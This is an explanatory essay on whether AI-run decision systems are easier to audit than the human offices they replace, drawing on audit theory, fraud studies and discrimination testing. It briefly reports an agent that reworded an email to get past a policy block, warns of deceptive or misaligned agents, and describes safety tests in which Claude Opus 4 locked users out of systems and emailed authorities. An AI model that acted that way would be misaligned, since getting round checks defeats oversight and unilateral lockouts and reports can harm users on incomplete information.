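# Whether AI-run systems are more auditable than the human institutions they replace

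## What does it mean to audit an institution or an AI system?

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines how the people or systems that did it behaved, and compares their conduct with a standard. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the vocabulary of auditing to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed. By the early twelfth century the crown ran centralised audits and took accounts twice a year. Courts of audit, ombudsmen and inspectors still do this work, using methods developed for decisions that people made.

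Many of those decisions have since moved into software. An AI-run system is one in which software makes most of the decisions that people used to make, using fixed rules, a trained scoring model or AI agents. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it includes some systems with no machine learning. Such systems may be easier or harder to audit than the offices they replace. Auditability is how far an outsider with the right to look can establish what happened, whether the rules allowed it, why it happened and who is responsible.

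A hypothetical benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. At first, fifty clerks each decide about 2,000 claims. A clerk reads the form, checks the claimant's income, perhaps makes a phone call, and grants or refuses the claim. Later, the office switches to software for these decisions and keeps a small staff for complaints and maintenance.

The Dutch student grants agency went through the same change as the imaginary office, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes. The agency's officials once had wide leeway. For example, a department head might see a student arrive by car and conclude that he could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and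 printed the letter by itself, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

The imaginary office might miscalculate a deadline. The law allows claimants 28 days to answer a letter, counting from the day it arrives. If the office counts from the day it printed the letter instead, it refuses people who answered in time. Suppose 3,000 claims a year depend on those few days. If one clerk in five makes the mistake, the office wrongly refuses about 600 people, scattered through the files of ten clerks. If the mistake is in the software, the office wrongly refuses all 3,000.

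### What auditors do

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, sets out their shared rules in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). Under these rules, an audit has at least three parties: the auditor, the body responsible for the work, and the intended users of the findings, such as a parliament or the public. It also needs criteria, which may come from laws, regulations or good practice.

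What an audit finds depends on its criteria. A financial audit of the benefits office checks whether its accounts are free from material misstatement, and might well find nothing wrong, since the books correctly show that the 3,000 got no money. A performance audit assesses economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and could rate the office highly for its speed. Only a compliance audit, which checks whether the refusals followed the law, directly tests for the 28-day fault.

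Auditors gather evidence from transaction records, correspondence, their own observation and the testimony of staff, and they may redo a calculation or a whole procedure themselves. This evidence can support what INTOSAI calls reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, which means only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a breach. If auditors cannot get the evidence they need, and the gap is both material and pervasive, they disclaim an opinion, which is neither a pass nor a fail.

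Writers on AI have borrowed most of this. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation being audited, an external auditor is independent but works under contract to it, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or journalist, has no contract with it. They also distinguish retrospective audits, which look at past behaviour, from prospective audits, which test a system before its release or on cases that have not yet arisen.

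Testing the software is only part of an audit, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and warns against drawing conclusions about an organisation from one component of it. An auditor who feeds 1,000 sample claims to the benefits software and gets 1,000 correct answers still doesn't know whether anyone opens the complaints. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

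### Transparency, explanation and accountability

Auditability is easy to confuse with transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and with explanation, which means that a person can learn why a decision came out as it did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from both, defining it as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against a standard, whether or not the system is itself transparent or explainable. The benefits office could publish every line of its code and still keep no record of individual refusals. It could also send each claimant a clear but false explanation, such as "your reply came after the deadline".

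*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. The same system may therefore be auditable for one question ("who made this model?") but not for another ("what did its makers do about bias?").

For Bovens, an actor is accountable when it must answer for its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question and judge it, and when it may suffer consequences as a result. Transparency alone falls short of this because it does not necessarily involve any particular forum. If the office publishes its rules on a website but nobody has the standing to question the director about them, the director is not accountable. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can often expose mismanagement without being able to enforce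 a remedy. Parliament then has to press the minister, and the minister has to press the agency.

Bovens defines the actor as a person or an organisation. A committee cannot summon a program or cut its pay, so it seems that some person or body must answer for an AI-run system. Finding the right one was difficult long before AI, and Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people handle each policy, and people leave before their ideas take effect, so the result is an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation liable as a body, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member alike, or hold each official responsible for their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is morally far better, though outsiders often struggle to work out who did what.

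Accountability can have a weaker meaning in computer science. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as achieved once an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. This definition doesn't require the violations to have consequences. Bovens's definition is better for comparing institutions because it excludes those where every fault is discovered but nothing is done about it.

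### The six steps of an audit

To end in a remedy, an audit has to get through six steps.

1. **A record exists.** If neither the clerk nor the software kept the date on which the letter arrived, nobody can show from the file that a claimant answered in time.
2. **The auditor can obtain it.** The paper files may be in a basement that the ombudsman has the power to enter, while the code belongs to a contractor who pleads trade secrecy. It can equally be the other way round.
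3. **The auditor can understand it.** A clerk's private abbreviations are one obstacle, and a model that consists of millions of numbers is another.
4. **The auditor finds the fault.** Somebody has to look at the right claims with the right question in mind. A random sample of 100 claims would contain about three of the software's 3,000 wrong refusals, and most likely none of the clerks' 600.
5. **The auditor can attribute it.** The candidates include the clerk, the supervisor who trained her, the analyst who turned the statute into code and the manager who signed it off.
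6. **Someone corrects it.** The office has to change how it counts and reopen the old refusals. INTOSAI gives audit offices a part in following up whether the body has dealt with what they found.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. If software stores every date to the second but the contractor will not hand over the data, the audit passes the first step and stops at the second. A clerks' office with disorganized files but staff who are willing to talk may do badly on records and well on attribution. An audit may also go well up to the fifth step, only for a minister to shelve the report.

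Other writers divide the sequence differently. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building the capacity to sanction it. Nian and colleagues give five conditions for AI agents: the record must show the actions, cover the circumstances around them, allow a check against policy, identify who was responsible, and be safe from tampering. Each can fail while the others hold. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information that the log format leaves out, nobody can decide from the log whether the system kept the rule, however many events it contains. For the benefits office, a million entries without a delivery date cannot settle the 28-day question. The five conditions cover the evidence but not whether anybody acts on the finding.

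### What clerks and software leave behind

An auditor of a human institution can read its files, minutes and emails, and can learn whatever its staff remember and are willing to tell. When a clerk refuses a request, her reason is in the file only if she wrote it there. Otherwise the auditor has to ask her.

An AI-run system leaves behind its code, the successive versions of any model it used, and its logs, which are automatic records, made at the time, of what it received, did and produced. Systems built on language models (programs that have learned from large bodies of text to write text of their own) may also leave a chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers or acts. Waltersdorfer and colleagues caution that recording everything is seldom feasible or even sensible, partly because of privacy. They also count the unwritten knowledge of the people around a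 system as part of it. After automation, the office still produces minutes, emails and testimony, but they concern the purchase and design of software more than any single claim.

How much these traces are worth to an auditor depends on the kind of system.

**Fixed-rule software** applies instructions that people wrote. Examples are the Dutch student grants system and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. Bovens and Zouridis note that detailed laws with an if/then structure translate easily into such programs, and an auditor who has the code can look up which day the count starts from. But discretion passes from the clerks to the designers and legal staff who decide what a vague term in the statute will mean in the program. At the student grants agency, they built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the system, and the administrative court rejected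 it. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis treated it as an open question whom these people answer to.

**A trained scoring model** gives each new claim a number, such as an estimated risk of fraud, which staff or other software act on. Engineers fit the model to past cases instead of writing the rule themselves. Suppose they train one on the clerks' old refusals. The model may learn that claimants in districts with slow post tend to lose, and so reproduce the 28-day mistake even though no line of its code mentions days. Reading the code will not reveal this, so auditors tend to look for patterns across many outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and reported systemic racial bias, as Verma and colleagues recount. A very common measure for such systems is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases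 that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, a fraud detector run on 100,000 honest claims flags 1,000 of them.

**An AI agent** is a program built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, databases or code. In the benefits office it might read the claim, query the tax records, write to the claimant and close the case. The auditor then has more to read and can miss more. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both acts, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the wording and tried again, or that a human approved the second attempt. Without those facts, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them. Agents may also be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their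 operators or the public intend. Auditors have always had to allow for lying by clerks, but with agents they may have to allow for it by the software too. Brundage and colleagues expect the risk from deliberately deceptive outputs to grow as systems become more capable.

### Tests and access

Auditors can test a system as well as read its records. In a replay, they run a past decision again with the same system and inputs to see whether the result is the same. In a counterfactual test, they change one feature of a case, keep the rest fixed and check whether the decision changes. For example, they might change a refused claimant's address to a district with quick post and see whether the claim is still refused. The nearest equivalent to a counterfactual test for human decision-makers is the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send them matched applications that differ in one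 trait and compare the responses.

Testing software requires access to it. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its internal workings. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They like it because nobody can dispute that the answers came from the system, and because the same test works on systems of different design. They concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put more weight on what black-box access misses. They want auditors to also have white-box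 access and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Black-box access would be enough to find the 28-day fault if the auditor already suspected the deadline and submitted claims on either side of it. An auditor with no such suspicion would probably find the fault faster by reading the design documents.

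## How does wrongdoing in human institutions come to light, and what does automation remove?

Auditors often start from a suspicion that someone else raised. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about how the frauds they investigated came to light. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone used their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense.

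Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, while internal audit found 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. External audit found about 2 per cent, although 83 per cent of the victim organisations had external auditors check their accounts. The small size of many of the frauds helps explain this low share, because external auditors look for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and the median loss was $104,000.

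Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, and outsiders such as customers, suppliers and competitors gave 34 per cent. Nearly a quarter of all the frauds therefore came to light because an employee told someone. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was detected, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring, but such monitoring caught only a few per cent of cases.

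These are mostly crimes against an employer, who usually wants to find them. The pattern is different when the company itself deceives people. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded smaller companies, cases that were dismissed and settlements below $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

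Employees exposed 17 per cent of these frauds, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator (7 per cent). The media and regulators of other industries exposed 13 per cent each. Employees' true share may be higher, since some of the others may have acted on an employee's secret tip.

Dyck and colleagues argue that employees matter because they may come across fraud in their normal work, while a lawyer or securities regulator has to go looking for it. Rewards also seem to help. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But of the employees who gave their names when they exposed fraud, 82 per cent said that their employers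 had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Neither study covers anything quite like the benefits office's 28-day fault, in which the office misapplies the law but nobody steals money. Staff might find such a fault easier to raise because nobody is trying to hide it, or they might never notice it. The fraud percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how unlawful decisions come to light.

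### The fraud that nobody finds

Both studies include only detected frauds. Suppose an organisation suffers 100 frauds. Colleagues can see 60 of them, and they report half. The other 40 are hidden in the accounts, where only auditors look, and the auditors find four. Tips then account for 30 of the 34 detected frauds, or 88 per cent, even though they exposed none of the 40 in the accounts.

The same problem affects comparisons between the periods before and after automation. If the benefits office gets fewer tips after installing the software, there may be less wrongdoing or fewer people who could see it.

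Economists have used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke, people suspected all of Andersen's clients. The clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully, and journalists and investors searched them for similar frauds. None of the companies could have expected this, and frauds they had already begun faced much more scrutiny than similar frauds at companies with other auditors.

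The estimate relies on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then:

*share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught*

For example, if 2 per cent of other companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one in three.

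The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The estimated detection rate ranged from 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 per cent for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took action. The best estimate was 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 24 to 45 per cent). In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If only a third of frauds are detected, the share of large companies committing one would be about 10 per cent.

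There is decent evidence for the first assumption. Andersen's clients did not look more prone to fraud before the collapse, and they were no more likely than other companies to be caught in the two years after the period of heavy scrutiny. The second assumption is almost certainly false, and if some frauds stayed hidden even under heavy scrutiny, the normal detection rate is below a third. On the other hand, nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that a calmer auditor would reasonably have let pass, which would make the amount of hidden misconduct look larger than it was.

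Human institutions are therefore fairly easy to improve on, at least for fraud at large companies. An AI-run system could miss half of all wrongdoing and still catch more than they do. Whether it would catch more depends partly on what happens to the people who currently supply the tips.

### What leaves with the clerks

Suppose the director of the benefits office knows that the 28 days run from delivery, but orders staff to count from printing because it saves money. If fifty clerks decide claims, all fifty have to hear the order. Any of them could question it, refuse to follow it, leak it to a journalist or testify about it later. With software, the director might need only an analyst to change the rule and two colleagues to test it.

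If each person who knows about the order has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the fifty clerks will report it is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. For three software staff, it is about 6 per cent.

This overstates the difference somewhat. Clerks share managers and habits, so they are not independent of each other, and an office that frightens one into silence probably silences most of them. The analyst may also understand the order better than any clerk, because she has to write the rule down exactly. Automation doesn't remove every insider. Colleen Taylor, an Australian official, warned her superiors about Robodebt, and an insider wrote a memo in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

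Arguments between staff also leave evidence. A clerk who thinks the office is counting wrongly might email her supervisor, who then asks the legal department for a memo. An auditor who finds these documents can establish what the managers knew and when. Fixed-rule software can refuse 3,000 people a year without anyone writing such an email. Its log may record each refusal better than the clerks' files did, but it will contain no objections to the rule.

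An office that automates its work may also close its public counter. A clerk who hears the same complaint from a dozen claimants in a week may suspect that the office has made a mistake. An online form could collect the same complaints and would probably sort them better, but someone with the authority to act still has to read them. It matters whether outsiders have someone to tell, because they gave about a third of the tips in ACFE's cases.

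*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole states. It argues that governments serve their citizens as well as they do partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law. All of this limits how far a government can go against the people it relies on.

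If AI systems take over this work, the limit becomes weaker, even if the laws and elections stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison supports only part of their argument, because a government with oil money can do without much of its citizens' tax but still needs human police officers and clerks. No state has yet tried to govern without them, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen.

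*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of this kind, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The forecast about whole states may well depend on that assumption. But even without such progress, automation can remove the clerks who could object, as it did when the Dutch student grants agency handed its routine decisions to ordinary computers in the 1980s.

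A bigger problem for the argument is that people's cooperation can protect bad conduct as well as good. Officials often carry out unjust orders, and some who obstruct their superiors do so to protect their own income.

### The clerks who steal

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI-run government might have less low-level corruption. Good evidence shows that even simple software can reduce it. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a new payment system, which used no AI, in the Indian state of Bihar.

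The trial concerned a national scheme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Some of the money went to "ghost workers", who existed only on paper. Under the old system, a village council received money for wages in advance. When the money ran out, the council certified that it had spent it and asked for more, without listing the people it had paid. Officials at two higher levels then had to approve the request. The workers' names often took months to reach the public database, and by then a worker might have moved away or forgotten which days she had worked. Village heads estimated that officials illicitly took 21 to 30 per cent of the scheme's spending.

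Under the new system, councils received no advance for wages. A local official entered the workers' names and the amounts owed, and the system released the money automatically, without approval from the higher levels. Banerjee and colleagues could not tell from theory alone whether this would reduce theft. Auditors could check claims sooner, which should discourage local officials from stealing. But those officials would have to share less of the proceeds with their superiors, which might encourage them to steal more.

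The researchers worked with the state government to introduce the system in 69 randomly chosen blocks (local administrative areas) and used another 126 as the comparison group. The area had a population of 33 million.

Over seven months, spending was 24 per cent lower in the blocks with the new system. A survey of 9,670 households found no matching fall in employment or wages, but the estimates are imprecise because few of these households had taken part in the scheme. Other evidence also pointed to less theft. The share of single-worker households in the payment records that researchers could not match to a census was 5 per cent lower under the new system, and the median wealth that officials declared was 14 per cent lower. In the months just after the trial, audits found irregularities in 10 per cent of cases in the reformed areas and 5 per cent elsewhere, a difference that Banerjee and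 colleagues attribute to better audits.

One of the researchers had helped design the reform as the senior official in Bihar's rural development department. This calls for some caution, but the random assignment and varied data make the result hard to dismiss. India later introduced a similar system nationwide. Spending on wages fell by 19 per cent in the first year and stayed lower for several years.

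Workers did not do so well out of the trial. They waited longer for their wages, and the savings went to the government.

The trial ended early because officials in the scheme put intense pressure on the state government to stop it. The only figures available then came from administrative records, which showed lower spending and longer delays, so the officials could argue that the new system was ruining the scheme. The researchers needed their household survey, which didn't depend on the officials' records, to argue that spending had fallen because theft had.

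These officials used their power to obstruct, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as a safeguard, to stop a reform that was costing them money. So automation can remove both a check on abuse and a source of it, sometimes by replacing a single person.

The trial is weaker evidence for replacing local staff, since the software replaced only the approvals by higher officials. Local officials still ran the work sites and entered the workers' names. The records also became more useful because auditors could check them with the workers. Auditors cannot identify a ghost worker from a list of names without someone going to the village and asking for that person.

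### Where the opportunity moves

When software takes over a decision, the chance to profit from it passes to the people who control the software, including the officials who buy it, the contractors who maintain it and anyone who can change its data or override its results. There are fewer of them than there were clerks, but each can do more damage. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee and $475,000 when it was an owner or executive.

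Albania is an inconclusive case. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, and put it in charge of public procurement. He promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. He argued that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

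The national agency that built and runs Diella then came under criminal investigation, and prosecutors had its director and her deputy placed under house arrest. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), prosecutors allege that people in charge of the agency rigged tenders for a criminal group, supposedly in return for bribes, and that the group won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development and that no court had yet convicted anyone.

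None of this shows that Diella moved corruption elsewhere. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. ABC Color also reports no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. But if Diella ever evaluates bids, an honest result will depend on the agency that maintains it. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

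The case also involves an outsider, a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. By his account in 24 Ore, men seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. If software evaluated the bids, rival bidders would still have a reason to complain. But they could find it harder to make their case if they couldn't learn how the software had scored their bids.

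### Could the software report wrongdoing?

An AI agent that handled every claim would see far more than any clerk, and it would have no job to lose by reporting wrongdoing. It might therefore provide some of the tips that are lost when automation replaces employees.

In May 2025 Anthropic published safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4, including scenarios in which the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave the model access to a command line and told it to take initiative. In some of these tests, it locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Because the scenarios were artificial and the instructions encouraged bold action, the tests are a poor guide to how often an agent in an ordinary office would report wrongdoing.

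False accusations could be a serious problem. An agent may see a strange payment without knowing that the legal department approved it the week before. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 100,000 claims involve wrongdoing by staff. If the agent reports 90 of these and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the rest, the ombudsman receives 90 sound reports and 999 false ones. Someone with a grudge could also plant documents for the agent to find.

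A higher threshold for reporting would reduce false accusations, but the office would still control the agent. It could forbid the agent to contact outsiders, remove its access to email or choose a model that its developer had trained not to report anyone. An office with something to hide would have the most reason to do this. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI systems attractive partly because, if successfully controlled, they would not be corrupt or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

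Using more agents would not restore the protection that many clerks provided. Fifty copies of the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same choice. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the director's order and they all always make the same choice, the chance that any of them reports it is still 2 per cent.

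## Why might AI decisions be easier to examine than human ones?

An auditor who gets no tip has to search for faults, and software may make that search much easier. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument for this. It is about American discrimination law, but much of its reasoning applies wherever someone has to sort people, whether for jobs, loans, bail or benefits.

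American law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. In some fields it also forbids disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others and the organisation cannot justify it. A gap in results doesn't prove either. If the benefits office refuses 12 per cent of immigrants' claims and 10 per cent of everyone else's, the clerks may be prejudiced, the rules may be harder for immigrants to meet, or the claims themselves may differ. Kleinberg and colleagues think these explanations are very hard to tell apart when people make the decisions, but that it could be much easier with algorithms, provided the law forces organisations to keep the right materials and hand them over.

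### Do people know why they decided?

People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, or may not know them. In the classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one, they asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked.

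Kleinberg and colleagues cite a similar result from experiments on helping strangers. People are less likely to help when others are present, but participants kept denying that this had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked.

In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed about a quarter of the switches at most. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as liking earrings that the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing.

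The experiments involved trivial choices, whereas an official who refuses a claim usually has to give reasons that someone can check against the file. A clerk who counts the 28 days from the date of printing could probably tell an auditor that. The experiments are more worrying for decisions that leave room for discretion, such as whether a claimant seems honest.

Such decisions can also vary widely from one official to another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often American asylum officers and judges granted asylum. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had an 88 per cent chance of success with one judge and a 5 per cent chance with another. Each judge could presumably have defended any single decision, so an auditor reading one file might have noticed nothing wrong. The disparity showed up only when the researchers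 compared large numbers of decisions.

### What the builders of a model have to spell out

A manager can say she wants "good workers" without defining the term, but someone who trains a scoring model has to be more specific. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such a system involves two programs. The trainer works through past cases and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. Before the trainer can run, people have to choose the outcome it will predict, the information it may use and the past cases it will learn from, and an auditor can question each of these choices.

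Suppose a police force chooses to rank applicants with a model that predicts how many arrests they will make. The model will give higher ranks to people who resemble officers with many arrests, and may give low ranks to people who would be good at winning a neighbourhood's trust. An auditor can ask why the force chose arrests. A dishonest answer is risky because years of performance reviews and promotions show what the force has actually valued.

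The choice of what information to collect can also be unfair. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. The past cases used to train a model can bias it too. If a manager who feels threatened by capable women has hired only women who interviewed badly, a model trained on his recruits will underrate women.

An auditor with all these materials can repeat the training. If her version predicts the chosen outcome much better than the company's does, the company may have tampered with its model or built it carelessly. She can also train a screener on invented data in which Black applicants perform better than white ones. If that screener still prefers white applicants, something in the training program is probably wrong.

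An auditor can examine an AI system's decisions by running it. This is necessary because, as Kleinberg and colleagues accept, nobody can work out in general what a program will do just by reading its code.

A stated objective is also easier to change. In his talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) described a model that he and others built to predict which defendants in New York would commit crimes if released before trial. In simulations, using the model's rankings could have cut the number of people in jail by about 40 per cent without more crime, but the results were slightly less equal between races than the judges' decisions. The team then required the same release rate for every race and kept almost all of the gains. The simulations relied on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Still, a courthouse full of judges given the same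 instruction would probably not carry it out as precisely.

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to models trained to predict a particular outcome, and say that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. This limit matters for newer systems such as language models. If the benefits office uses one to judge claims, it will rarely have the text the developer trained it on, and the office's written instructions may be the only choice of outcome the auditor can question. She can still test how the model treats different claims, but the original argument is much weaker without the training data and a clear choice of outcome to examine.

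### The condition

All this depends on a legal duty to store every component of the system, including the training data, and to make it available for examination and experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their later paper, *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), repeats the argument and again makes it conditional on changes to the law.

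They admit that storage could be expensive, especially for systems such as web search that take in new data constantly. But American law already requires costly records when the stakes are high enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made firms keep a record of every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

Many public agencies lack the expertise to build AI systems, so they buy them from companies that want to keep the workings secret. These companies can also charge a lot for updates, and an agency that can't afford them may keep using a model trained on outdated data.

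Mullainathan (2019) wrote in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* that the United States did not yet have the regulation this would require. He wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors and a duty to keep records. An organisation can block most of the tests if it can refuse access.

### Testing fifty clerks and one program

Suppose an ombudsman suspects that a benefits office treats people with foreign-sounding names worse. To test the clerks, she sends them invented claims that differ only in the name. She expects them to refuse 10 per cent of the claims with local names and 12 per cent of the others.

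Some difference will appear by chance, so she needs enough claims to rule that out. By convention, she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of claims she needs in each group is roughly:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for her two error rates. With refusal rates of 0.10 and 0.12, this gives 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800.

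She therefore has to invent about 7,600 claims without anyone noticing, which is nearly four years' work for one clerk. If she spreads them over all fifty clerks, each gets about 150. The results may show that the office discriminates on average, but 150 claims per clerk are far too few to show which clerks are responsible.

With the software, she can run a counterfactual test on 1,000 real claims, changing only the name. If the software is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, the name must have caused any change in the decision. Suppose the software refuses 50 claims only when the name is foreign and 30 only when it is local. The overall gap is two percentage points, the same as with the clerks, but she now knows exactly which 80 claims depended on the name and can look for what they have in common. A comparison of refusal rates would have hidden the 30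 claims refused because of a local name.

An auditor could run all 100,000 of the year's claims through the software and avoid sampling error. But if the software sometimes gives different answers to identical inputs, as many language models do, she has to run each claim several times and needs statistics again.

### Résumés and risk scores

Mullainathan has helped test both people and software for racial bias. In the first study, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and randomly gave half of them a distinctively Black name. Résumés with white names got 50 per cent more calls from employers.

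Mullainathan compares his study with Bertrand to a covert operation. They collected advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for employers to call. At the end they knew that employers discriminated on average, but not whether any particular company did.

Identifying which companies discriminate took a much larger experiment. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, in different counties, and sent each job four pairs of applications, each with one Black and one white name. They had a research grant and help from 29 undergraduate volunteers.

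Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. By the ombudsman's formula, detecting a gap of that size at a single company would take about 6,500 applications in each group, but the average company received fewer than 800 in total. Using matched pairs somewhat reduces the number needed. Kline and colleagues also used statistical methods that draw on the results from all the companies to judge each one. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and would expect at most about one of those to be wrongly identified.

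The law is also unsettled on whether organisations that send fake applicants have standing to sue an employer over the results. The public did not learn which companies the researchers had tested until 2024, when Kline, Rose and Walters graded 97 of them by name in *A Discrimination Report Card*.

Mullainathan's other study examined software. American hospitals run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so many hospitals use a commercial algorithm to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

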